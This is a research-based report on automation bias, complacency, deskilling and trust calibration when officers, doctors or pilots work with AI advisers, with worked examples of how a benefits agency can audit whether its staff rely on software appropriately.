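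Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the failure was in the valve, not the software. One would expect a good assistant to help a crew deal with a broken valve, so the result was unsurprising. They argued that a proper test would have made the software suggest the wrong step or stop working. They also objected to measuring situation awareness by asking operators how important various readings were, since an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.

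They also objected that eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference, that the experiment did not measure routine performance, and that Jamieson and Skraaning had discounted the operators' own opinions. The operators had reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased.

In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning responded to the criticism that they had too little data by adding results from two more scenarios. They again found no significant effect on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70). They also complained of a double standard, since the 2014 meta-analysis had itself accepted many indirect measures of situation awareness. The extra data make it less likely that they missed a large effect, but more trials of the same kind cannot show how operators respond when the software itself gives bad advice.

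In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Jamieson and Skraaning argue that researchers have never agreed on what an automation failure is. After reviewing three aviation incidents, they held that automation fails when it stops working, but also when it follows its programming in conditions its designers did not foresee. The wrong proposal on the cleaner's claim is a failure of this second kind. An agency could not learn how its officers would respond to such a proposal from an experiment in which the screen goes blank.

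Wickens and colleagues describe the effect's relevance to complex real work as an open question. They point out that accident reports often cite lost situation awareness as a cause, and Wickens's examples include the Air France and Asiana crashes. Those crews were experienced, so expertise does not rule the problem out. But accident reports cannot show how common the problem is, because nobody writes one when a crew notices a fault and corrects it.

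### Do people lose the skill?

Few of these experiments lasted more than a few hours, which is too short for people to lose their skills. The best-known recent evidence on skill loss comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous, and the centres had introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. The researchers compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without the software, some before the centres introduced it and some after.

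The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of these examinations before the software arrived and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to HMP Global Learning Network, so the true effect could be quite small or very large. Each of these experienced doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, the researchers told The Hospitalist.

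The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software, so something else may have changed at the same time. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software was introduced. Busier doctors might have found fewer growths anyway. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) therefore treats the result as a sign of possible harm that other studies would need to confirm.

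A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not confirm it. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

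| | Before | With the software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after it stopped using the software than before it started. Six of the 13 doctors had a lower rate at the end, five had a higher one and two had about the same. The software had clearly helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but most of them showed no obvious decline when they went back to working without it.

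The difference in timing may explain why the two studies had different results. The Polish doctors were still using the software for some patients when their work without it was measured, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and end when doctors stop using the software. If so, the Polish doctors still knew how to find adenomas but may have searched less actively because they were used to the software pointing things out. Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegian doctors showed no loss because they had not relied much on the software, which never improved their results.

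An office could easily reproduce the Polish arrangement. Many agencies let software handle or advise on ordinary claims and leave the unusual ones to officers, as the Dutch child benefit system did. An officer might then approve recommendations all morning and decide a difficult claim alone in the afternoon, when even a temporary loss of attention would matter.

Bainbridge's worry about the next generation is harder to test, because it concerns people who never learn the work by hand. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with AI went on to have better quality scores than doctors who trained without it. The study covered only six doctors and used existing records, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that trainees can also learn from the software. Software that marks a growth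 shows the trainee where to look, whereas a new officer may learn much less from a recommendation to reduce an award, unless it also shows which facts led to it.

### What carries over to an office

A pilot who takes over from an autopilot may have seconds to work out what is happening, but a benefits claim does not change while an officer reads it, so the officer can put the recommendation aside, open the payslips and start again. Bainbridge thought that people without time pressure could be impressive problem solvers, and this is the best reason to expect officers to do better than pilots. This advantage depends on the caseload, because an officer with six minutes per file is also under time pressure.

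In other respects, mistakes are harder to catch in an office. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems "should fail obviously". If the benefits software goes offline, every officer knows at once, but a wrong recommendation appears on the same screen and in the same format as a right one. Most experiments on breakdowns measure how well people cope once they know the machine has failed, whereas an officer first has to notice the error. Researchers study failures to notice as "complacency" and "automation bias".

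Officers also get much less feedback than the people steering the robotic arm, who saw it hit the table. An officer who wrongly reduces the cleaner's award may find out months later, when a tribunal overturns the decision, or never, if the cleaner does not appeal. So officers could approve wrong recommendations for years and have no reason to think their judgment was slipping.

An AI adviser could still be worth buying even if it produced the lumberjack pattern. Suppose an agency's officers decide 1,000 claims, and the software would be right about 900 of them and wrong about 100. Without the software, the officers get 820 of the 900 right and 60 of the 100, or 880 in total. With it, they get 890 of the 900 right but only 30 of the 100, or 920 in total. The agency makes 40 fewer mistakes overall. But on the claims the software gets wrong, the officers' success rate halves, and 30 people who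 would have received the right decision now receive the wrong one.

Those 30 people probably have something in common, such as irregular earnings or back pay, because software tends to make the same mistake in similar cases. An agency that measured only its overall accuracy would report an improvement and might never find them.

Better software would make fewer errors, but it could also make the remaining ones harder to catch. Bainbridge observed that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in. If software is 90 per cent accurate, an officer who reviews 20 recommendations a day sees about two wrong ones a day. At 99 per cent, the officer sees about one a week and has far less practice at recognising errors.

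## What are complacency and automation bias, and what causes them?

*Complacency* is checking an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants. *Automation bias* is relying on a machine's output instead of searching for and weighing the evidence oneself. An officer who signs a wrong recommendation may have stopped checking the software, or may have looked at the evidence but let the software's answer outweigh it. Research on complacency began with people who monitor a system, such as pilots, while research on automation bias began with people who make decisions with a computer's help. An officer with an AI adviser does some monitoring and some decision-making.

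Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Suppose the benefits software flags missing documents and inconsistent figures but has no rule about expired leases. An officer who used to read every lease sees no flag, doesn't open the lease, and approves rent for a flat the tenant left in March.

A *commission error* is acting on a wrong machine output despite available evidence against it. In the hotel cleaner's case, an officer makes this error by signing the reduced award even though the file contains a payslip that lists £600 as back pay. A reminder to check each recommendation might prevent this error, but it would do little about the expired lease, because the software displayed nothing about it for the officer to check.

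### The founding experiments

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people worked on a simple flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine caught stayed high or stayed low for some people, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

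After about 20 minutes, people using the routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people using the one whose reliability changed. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. They were evidently able to monitor the system, but did it badly when they also had to steer and manage fuel.

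Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in 1999 that compared people working with and without an imperfect computer aid. Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target and also had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had the aid, which announced events and told them what to do, but it failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The researchers had warned these students that the aid could be wrong and told them that the gauges and map were always right.

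| Average per person | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it did not announce, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed about two-thirds of them, although the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one person followed none.

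The aid still improved the overall score because it was right on 88 events. On the 12 events it mishandled, students with the aid averaged 5.6 correct responses, while those without it averaged 11.8.

The students did not think the aid was infallible. On average they guessed it had announced 81 per cent of events, when it had announced 94 per cent. Those who felt it took over some of their responsibility made more errors of both kinds, as did those who felt it made them more accurate. Skitka asked about these feelings only after the task, and the correlations come from 39 people, so they are suggestive at best. They suggest that an officer who accepts that the software makes mistakes may still approve its incorrect outputs.

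### Where the attention goes

In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that attention is central to both. A person with several tasks gives most attention to the ones that seem to need it. Checking a reliable machine usually turns up nothing, so the person checks a little less and spends the time on something else. Checking less does no visible harm until the machine fails, so the person learns to treat it as safe. Workload, personality and the design of the system affect how much people cut back on checking.

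An officer might open the payslips for the first 50 recommendations and find that the software had calculated every income correctly. If the officer has a full inbox and a claimant waiting on the phone when the fifty-first arrives, skipping the payslips is an obvious way to save time.

But looking at the evidence does not always help. Manzey and colleagues ran experiments with a simulated spacecraft life-support system in which people had to click to see each reading, so the researchers knew which readings each person had opened. Some people who accepted a false diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to disprove it. Some of them seem to have noticed the contradiction and dismissed it, while others looked at the readings without taking them in. In a flight simulator study that Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues published in 1998, airline pilots shut down an engine after a false fire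 warning, and many later remembered supporting signs that had never appeared. A log showing that an officer opened the cleaner's payslip is therefore weak evidence that the officer noticed the back pay.

People are also more likely to miss things that are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for tools. The participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. The study didn't involve automation, but Parasuraman and Manzey's review describes a similar pattern in people who monitor machines. If software is 99 per cent accurate, its wrong recommendations are as rare as the tools in the second search.

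The 2010 review concluded that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices, that practice alone does not cure complacency, and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which occurs in teams as well as individuals.

The experiment on teams found more benefit from training than that summary implies. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs on the same kind of simulated flight. The pairs missed as many unannounced events and followed as many wrong instructions as the individuals, though both members of each pair were busy, because the second had 75 multiplication problems to solve to simulate a co-pilot's other duties. Telling the students that they must verify the aid's instructions made no significant difference, and neither did printing the word "Verify" beside each one. But students who learned specifically about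 omission and commission errors made about a third fewer commission errors, following an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. The lesson had no effect on omission errors.

Competing tasks cannot fully explain automation bias either. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, cites a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that mental load makes automation bias worse but that it also occurs when people have only one task. Even if an agency's officers had nothing to do but review recommendations, some automation bias would probably remain.

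### When is it reasonable not to check?

The psychologist Neville Moray argued in the early 2000s that researchers were too quick to call people complacent. If a system rarely fails and checking it takes time from other work, the best policy is to check it only occasionally. Someone who follows that policy perfectly will still miss a failure now and then, so a missed failure does not prove complacency. To prove it, researchers would have to calculate the best rate of checking from the system's reliability, the time a check takes and the harm an error would do, then show that the person checked less often.

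Suppose software gives an officer 100 recommendations on claims, and the officer has five hours to check them. A full check takes 15 minutes, so the officer can check 20, and it always finds any error. Eighty of the claimants have regular wages, and the software gets one in 200 of those claims wrong. The other 20 have irregular earnings, and it gets one in ten of those wrong. The officer checks all 20 irregular claims and signs the rest unread. Over ten such batches, the officer catches 20 errors and misses about four. If the officer instead chose 20 claims at random from each batch, they would catch only about five of the 24 errors.

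By Moray's standard, this officer is not complacent, despite signing 800 recommendations without opening the file. A colleague who checks only ten irregular claims per batch and spends the rest of the time on email is complacent, even in a week when none of the unchecked ones turns out to be wrong.

Researchers therefore need to record what people check as well as what they miss. Manzey's group did this by comparing the readings each person opened with those needed to verify the diagnosis. This benchmark is clear, but it is appropriate only if every diagnosis deserves full verification, which Moray questioned. An agency would also need to know how often its software is wrong on each type of claim and decide how much a wrongly reduced award matters. How much checking is enough may also depend on who is asked. The tenant loses money if an error goes unchecked, but checking takes time, so an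 officer whose manager counts only closed cases may find it rational to check less than the tenant would want.

Moray's objection weakens the 1993 experiment more than the 1999 one. In 1993, people had other tasks, so their missed failures do not show whether they divided their time badly. In 1999, students without the aid missed almost no events, although they had the same joystick task. Students with the aid checked less but did not follow the target significantly better, so they gained nothing on the joystick task from the attention they saved. It is also hard to justify following an instruction that contradicts a gauge one knows to be accurate.

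### Effort and attitudes to AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of research on AI risks, found that evidence of automation bias in work with generative AI had accumulated since January 2025. The strength of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. One study it cites, an online experiment with 2,784 people, tested several possible causes at once.

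Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed participants ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. They used the first three tables to create a good or bad first impression of the AI and scored participants on the other seven, four of which came with a wrong figure.

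Half the participants only had to mark a figure they thought was wrong, while the other half also had to type in the right one. The extra typing made people less likely to reject a wrong figure, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the study for this result. But it also made them less likely to reject a correct figure. Their overall accuracy was 68 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for those who did not have to type, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. The extra effort seems to have made people more reluctant to override any figure, right or wrong, without making them less accurate overall.

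Overriding a benefits recommendation can take much more effort than typing one number, so officers may be reluctant to do it. If the software is usually right, their reluctance could make the office more accurate, since most of the overrides it discouraged might have been mistaken. But it would harm claimants whose recommendations were wrong.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 participants had answered a survey about AI and automation. The more sceptical ones let fewer wrong figures through and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. The researchers could not assign people their attitudes, so this part of the study was not an experiment. Sceptics may be more careful in general, and the finding is not enough to justify an agency hiring only sceptics.

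Two other possible causes had no clear effect. A bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate tenth of participants did not improve accuracy, though the prize may have been too small to motivate many people. Whether the first three AI figures were all right or all wrong also made no clear difference. This result fits poorly with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which also says that early experience with a system strongly shapes later behaviour. It conflicts less with Parasuraman and Manzey's account, because three tables took only a few minutes and complacency in the 1993 experiment took about 20 minutes to appear.

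Detection depended heavily on the type of error. Participants caught 82 per cent of figures with wrong digits and about 77 per cent of figures copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent when they had to understand the reporting rules to see the problem. They spent about as long on wrong figures (54 seconds) as on correct ones (55), so time on the screen did not indicate whether a figure was wrong. The error in the cleaner's back pay is of the hardest type to catch, because the £1,500 matches the payslip.

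Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so some of these misses may come from the difficulty of the tables rather than automation bias. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment that did include such a comparison. Participants showed little bias when they chose between job applicants unaided, but when they saw recommendations from a simulated AI with a severe bias, they followed its picks around 90 per cent of the time.

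### Are experts less susceptible?

Most participants in these experiments were students or online workers with no stake in the answer. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) think this explains much of the disagreement in the literature. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, they reviewed studies of AI systems that give recommendations with explanations, and counted nine that found automation bias and four that did not.

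Five of the studies that found automation bias recruited crowd workers, who do small online jobs for pay, and gave them unfamiliar tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others tested experts on tasks outside their normal work. Only three tested experts on familiar tasks, and they found much weaker bias. All four studies that found no automation bias tested experts on familiar tasks. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that crowd workers hurry because they earn more by working fast, while professionals have a reason to check.

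This is encouraging for public agencies, whose officers are professionals doing their own job. But the comparison covers only a handful of studies, which also differed in other ways. For instance, the crowd workers were often predicting the future, which is harder than judging a present fact and may itself increase reliance on AI. The review's count is also slightly off, since its three groups of studies that found the bias add up to ten, not nine.

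Experts may avoid commission errors better than omission errors. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), experts labelled medical terms in text, some with suggestions from a model and some without. Those with suggestions corrected many of the model's mistakes but were less likely to look for terms it had not suggested. Of the compound terms that took some effort to find, the median expert with suggestions found 31 per cent, and the median expert without them found 64 per cent. Yet the experts with suggestions believed they had been more thorough. A benefits officer could similarly be good at correcting the software's income calculations but overlook a disability supplement that it left out.

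The best evidence that expertise does not solve the problem comes from a randomised experiment with teachers. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave teachers student work with a deliberately wrong mark and told them that either an AI or a person had assigned it. More than 1,300 teachers in Greece took part, according to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*. Marking is part of teachers' normal work, and they could change the mark.

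The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reported that when the suggested mark was too harsh, the teachers left 22 per cent more of the unfairness in place if they thought it came from an AI rather than a colleague. When the mark was too generous, the supposed source made no significant difference. The experiment does not show how the teachers would have marked the work without a suggestion, but it suggests that professional experience is a poor safeguard against unduly harsh recommendations, such as the cleaner's reduced award in a benefits office.

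## How can an agency tell whether its officers rely on AI correctly?

Asking officers whether they trust the software would be a poor way to learn how they use it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the expectation that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trust in this sense is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour. An officer with a full inbox may sign recommendations without trusting them, and an officer who trusts the software may ignore it because opening it takes too long. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire caught 53 per cent of an automatic system's failures, while low scorers caught 19 per cent.

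*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches what the system can do, overall and case by case. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the system's abilities and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them. They also describe two related properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much a person's trust varies with the system's ability. If the benefits software is excellent on regular wages and poor on irregular earnings, an officer who trusts it equally on both has poor resolution, even if that level of trust is about right on average.

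Specificity is how much trust depends on the particular function or moment. An officer who trusts the software to add up payslips but not to read a lease shows what Lee and See would call high functional specificity. An officer who trusts it less in the month after the benefit rules change, before anyone has updated it, shows high temporal specificity.

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named the two main ways of relying on automation badly as misuse, which is relying on it too much, and disuse, which is neglecting or underusing it. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mills where some operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Complacency and automation bias both lead to misuse,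 but an agency that guards only against them may push its officers into disuse.

### When officers rely on the software too little

Parasuraman and Riley blame much disuse on false alarms, which often occur because designers forget how rare the problem they want to detect is. Suppose 100 of an agency's 10,000 claims are fraudulent. Its software flags 90 of them, along with 495 (5 per cent) of the 9,900 honest claims. Only 90 of the 585 flags are right, so an officer who investigates them all will find no fraud in more than five out of six. Officers might reasonably start to skip the flags, and would then miss most of the fraud the software had found.

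People can also reject software that performs better than they do. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people choose whether to tie their pay to an algorithm's forecasts or a human's. Those who had watched the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

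Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that participants in the control groups chose the algorithm more often than the human, although other researchers often cite this result as proof that people dislike algorithms in general. In one of their own experiments, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received an estimate of 163 pounds and could then revise their guess. Those who thought an algorithm had produced the estimate moved 45 per cent of the way towards it on average, compared with 30 per cent for those who thought it came from other people. The true weight was 164 pounds, so both groups would have done better to move further.

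The two sets of results are compatible if people start out fairly willing to follow an algorithm and become less willing when they see it fail. Officers who review recommendations are looking for those failures, so they may become averse to the algorithm. Professional experience may increase this aversion. Logg and colleagues found that people who make forecasts for a living relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

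In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output, even slightly. An agency could therefore let officers adjust a proposed award instead of only accepting or rejecting it. That might reduce disuse, but some adjustments would make a correct award wrong.

### What an acceptance rate leaves out

*Appropriate reliance* is following recommendations when they are right and overriding them when they are wrong. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to renew a housing award, it is possible to write down exactly how reliance affects accuracy. Let *p* be the probability that a recommendation is right. Officers accept right recommendations at rate *a* and wrong ones at rate *b*. The share of decisions that come out right is then:

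accuracy = *p·a* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)

The first term covers the right recommendations that officers accept. The second covers the wrong ones that they override, which gives the right answer because there are only two possible answers. If the software decided alone, its accuracy would be *p*. Subtracting *p* from both sides gives the officers' contribution:

accuracy − *p* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*) − *p*(1 − *a*)

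The right-hand side is the share of all decisions that are correct overrides minus the share that are mistaken overrides. Officers and software together are therefore more accurate than the software alone only if more than half of the overrides are correct. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) bases its analysis on the same accounting.

Suppose two offices each decide 1,000 claims with software that is right about 900 of them.

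| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 855 | 895 |
| Right recommendations overridden (mistaken) | 45 | 5 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden (correct) | 20 | 60 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 80 | 40 |
| Acceptance rate | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| Accuracy | 87.5% | 95.5% |

Both offices accept 935 recommendations and override 65, so a manager could not tell them apart by acceptance rate alone. But Office B's overrides correct 55 more errors than they introduce, while Office A would make 25 fewer errors if it accepted every recommendation.

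Office A's officers do have some ability to spot errors. If they had picked their 65 overrides at random, only six or seven would have been correct, and their accuracy would have been 84.8 per cent. They got 20 right, which was still too few to improve on software that is 90 per cent accurate. Improving on the software gets harder as it becomes more accurate. To get half of their overrides right, officers must pick out recommendations five times as likely to be wrong as the average one when the software is 90 per cent accurate, and fifty times as likely when it is 99 per cent accurate.

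An acceptance rate is most informative when it is very high or very low. If it is 100 per cent, the officers have corrected nothing. If the software is 90 per cent accurate and officers accept less than 80 per cent of its recommendations, they must be doing worse than the software would alone, because they override it in more than 20 per cent of cases and it is wrong in only 10 per cent. Between those points, an agency can learn little from the rate. If officers accept 93.5 per cent of the same software's recommendations, their accuracy could be anywhere from 83.5 to 96.5 per cent. With less accurate software, the range can be much wider. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of people who accept two-thirds of the recommendations from an AI that is right two-thirds of the time. Their accuracy could be anywhere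 from a third to 100 per cent.

The half-of-overrides test needs two adjustments. When a claim has more than two possible outcomes, an officer can override a wrong award and substitute another wrong one, so getting just over half of the overrides "correct" may not be enough. The test also treats every error as equally bad. If Office A's 20 correct overrides each saved a tenant from eviction, and its 45 mistaken ones each overpaid someone by a few pounds, the agency might sensibly prefer Office A's review to no review.

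### Which data would tell the two offices apart?

An agency could have experienced officers decide a sample of claims again, without showing them the recommendation or the first decision. It should start with the overrides. Each office has only 65, so auditors could recheck them all and find that 20 were correct in Office A and 60 in Office B. For yes-or-no decisions, those counts are enough to establish whether the officers improve on the software. A random audit of 100 files would be much less useful, because it would include only six or seven overrides.

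To estimate how many errors officers missed, auditors have to sample accepted recommendations as well as rechecking overrides. In a sample of 200, they could expect about 17 wrong decisions in Office A and nine in Office B. Chance could easily narrow that gap, so the agency would want a larger sample before drawing conclusions about a single office, let alone a single officer.

Later outcomes, such as successful appeals, are easier to collect but reveal some errors more often than others. A claimant whose award was wrongly reduced may never appeal, and one whose award is too generous has no reason to. Other outcomes can't be observed at all, because if an officer refuses a visa, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have left on time. The same problem makes it hard to assess judges' decisions to override advice about whom to release before trial.

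A third source of data is planted test cases. The agency puts recommendations it knows to be wrong into the officers' queue and counts how many they catch, which measures *b* directly. The planted errors must resemble real ones. The experiment by Beck and colleagues showed that people catch wrong digits far more often than errors of interpretation, so an agency that planted only typing errors would greatly overestimate its officers' vigilance. The agency must also include some recommendations it knows to be right, since an officer who rejected everything would pass a test made up entirely of errors.

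All three methods need a right answer to compare with. The hotel cleaner's income has one, because £600 of it was back pay, but whether someone had good reason to quit a job is a matter of judgment, and two experienced referees may disagree about it. Even a small amount of auditor error distorts the results when real errors are rare. If auditors misjudged 5 per cent of files, they would find 38 of the 40 real errors among Office B's 935 accepted recommendations, but they would also mark about 45 correct decisions as wrong. They would therefore report 83 errors, twice the true number. In Office A they would report about 119 instead of 80. The audit would show about 30 per cent fewer errors of this kind in Office B than in Office A, when Office B actually makes half as many.

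An agency can reduce this problem by having two auditors decide each file independently. How often they disagree shows how much precision the agency can expect. The agency can also separate factual questions, such as which payments the software counted, from questions that the law leaves to the officer. For questions left to the officer, it may be fairer to ask whether a reasonable officer could have reached the decision, which means that an override might be neither correct nor mistaken.

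Past decisions are not a reliable substitute for an audit. If an agency tests its software on old files and treats the old rulings as the right answers, it will count the software as wrong for avoiding a past mistake and as right for repeating it.

### Do people and AI do better together?

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by choosing tasks with known answers. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as in the co-pilot model. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, did the same for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results.

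The table gives the average effects as Hedges' *g*, which is a difference in performance measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

| People with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis (95% interval) | 2026 analysis (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

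People working with AI did clearly better than people alone, but on average they did worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The second comparison matters less to an agency that cannot legally automate a decision, because its alternative is officers without software. But it shows that adding human review to good software does not necessarily make the results more accurate.

The 2024 averages combine very different results. People working with AI did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Both patterns appeared in one experiment. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. By the arithmetic above, mistaken overrides outnumbered correct ones by four in every hundred reviews.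 In identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the same type of AI 73 per cent, and people with the AI 90 per cent.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. That is plausible, but they compared different experiments rather than testing it directly. To tell whether its claims are more like the review experiment or the bird experiment, an agency needs to know how often its officers are right without the software, as well as how accurate the software is.

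The type of task mattered too. In the 2024 study, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone on decisions (*g* = −0.27) and slightly better on creative tasks, such as producing a text or an image (0.19). The gain on creative tasks was not statistically significant on its own, but the difference between the two types of task was. An officer's decision is the less promising type, though writing the letter that explains it may count as a creative task.

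The 2026 analysis is much larger, covering 1,955 effects from 420 papers. However, only 171 of those effects, from 54 experiments, involved a test of the AI alone, so the figure of −0.35 is based on a small part of the evidence. Excluding outlying experiments shrinks it to −0.20. Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. This supports having software gather the documents and the officer weigh them, although Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the experiments with divided work may have differed in other ways.

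They also found that people gained more from AI that explained its answers, whereas explanations had made no significant difference in 2024. An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) suggests one way this can happen. Explanations raised the share of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7 per cent of the time) than without them (40.0 per cent). If explanations make people follow all advice more readily, their scores will rise whenever most of the advice is right. Office A could likewise raise its accuracy from 87.5 to 90 per cent by stopping all review.

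Pooling answers from people and AI avoids the problem of overrides. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which groups that pooled answers from doctors and AI systems were more accurate than either doctors or AI alone. Doctors and AI made different mistakes, which tended to cancel out. Pooling works best when the answers are independent, and an officer who reads the AI's recommendation first no longer gives an independent answer.

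### Too much reliance, or reliance on the wrong cases?

Office A might do badly because its officers override the AI too often or because they override it on the wrong claims. These faults need different remedies, and researchers have developed measures to tell them apart. Most of these measures require the officer to decide first, then see the AI's recommendation and make a final decision.

Suppose officers in another office do this for 1,000 claims, and their first answer differs from the recommendation on 100. Of these, 60 involve regular wages, and the software is right about 54 of them. The other 40 involve irregular earnings, and the software is right about only ten. In their final decisions, the officers follow the software on 50 of the regular claims and 20 of the irregular ones. If they choose at random which recommendations to follow within each type, they will, on average, switch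 to the right answer in 50 of the 64 cases where the software is right and keep their own right answer in 16 of the 36 where it is wrong.

The first fraction, 78 per cent, is their relative AI reliance, and the second, 44 per cent, is their relative self-reliance. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formulas for both. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, about half of which used these measures. Some also reported how often people agreed with the AI, which has the same weakness as an acceptance rate. All but two of the studies tested novices, so an agency has few scores from professionals to compare with its own.

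The two percentages suggest that these officers give up their own right answers too easily, but they don't measure how much worse this makes the officers' decisions. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) measure this loss by comparing the officers with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information.

| How to settle the 100 disputed claims | Right decisions |
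|---|---|
| Always follow the software | 64 |
| What the officers did | 66 |
| Follow the software 70 times, on the best-chosen claims | 79 |
| Follow the software on regular wages only | 84 |

The baseline is always following the software, because always keeping the first answer would get only 36 right. The ideal decision-maker gets 84 right, 20 more than the baseline, by combining the two sources well. The officers gained only two of those 20 and lost the other 18 in two ways. They followed the software 70 times when the ideal number was 60, which lost them at least five right decisions, or 25 per cent of the possible gain. Guo and colleagues call this reliance loss. The other 13, or 65 per cent, are discrimination loss, which came from following the software on the wrong claims. Telling the officers to trust the software less would address the smaller problem. They would gain more from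 learning that it is less reliable on claims with irregular earnings.

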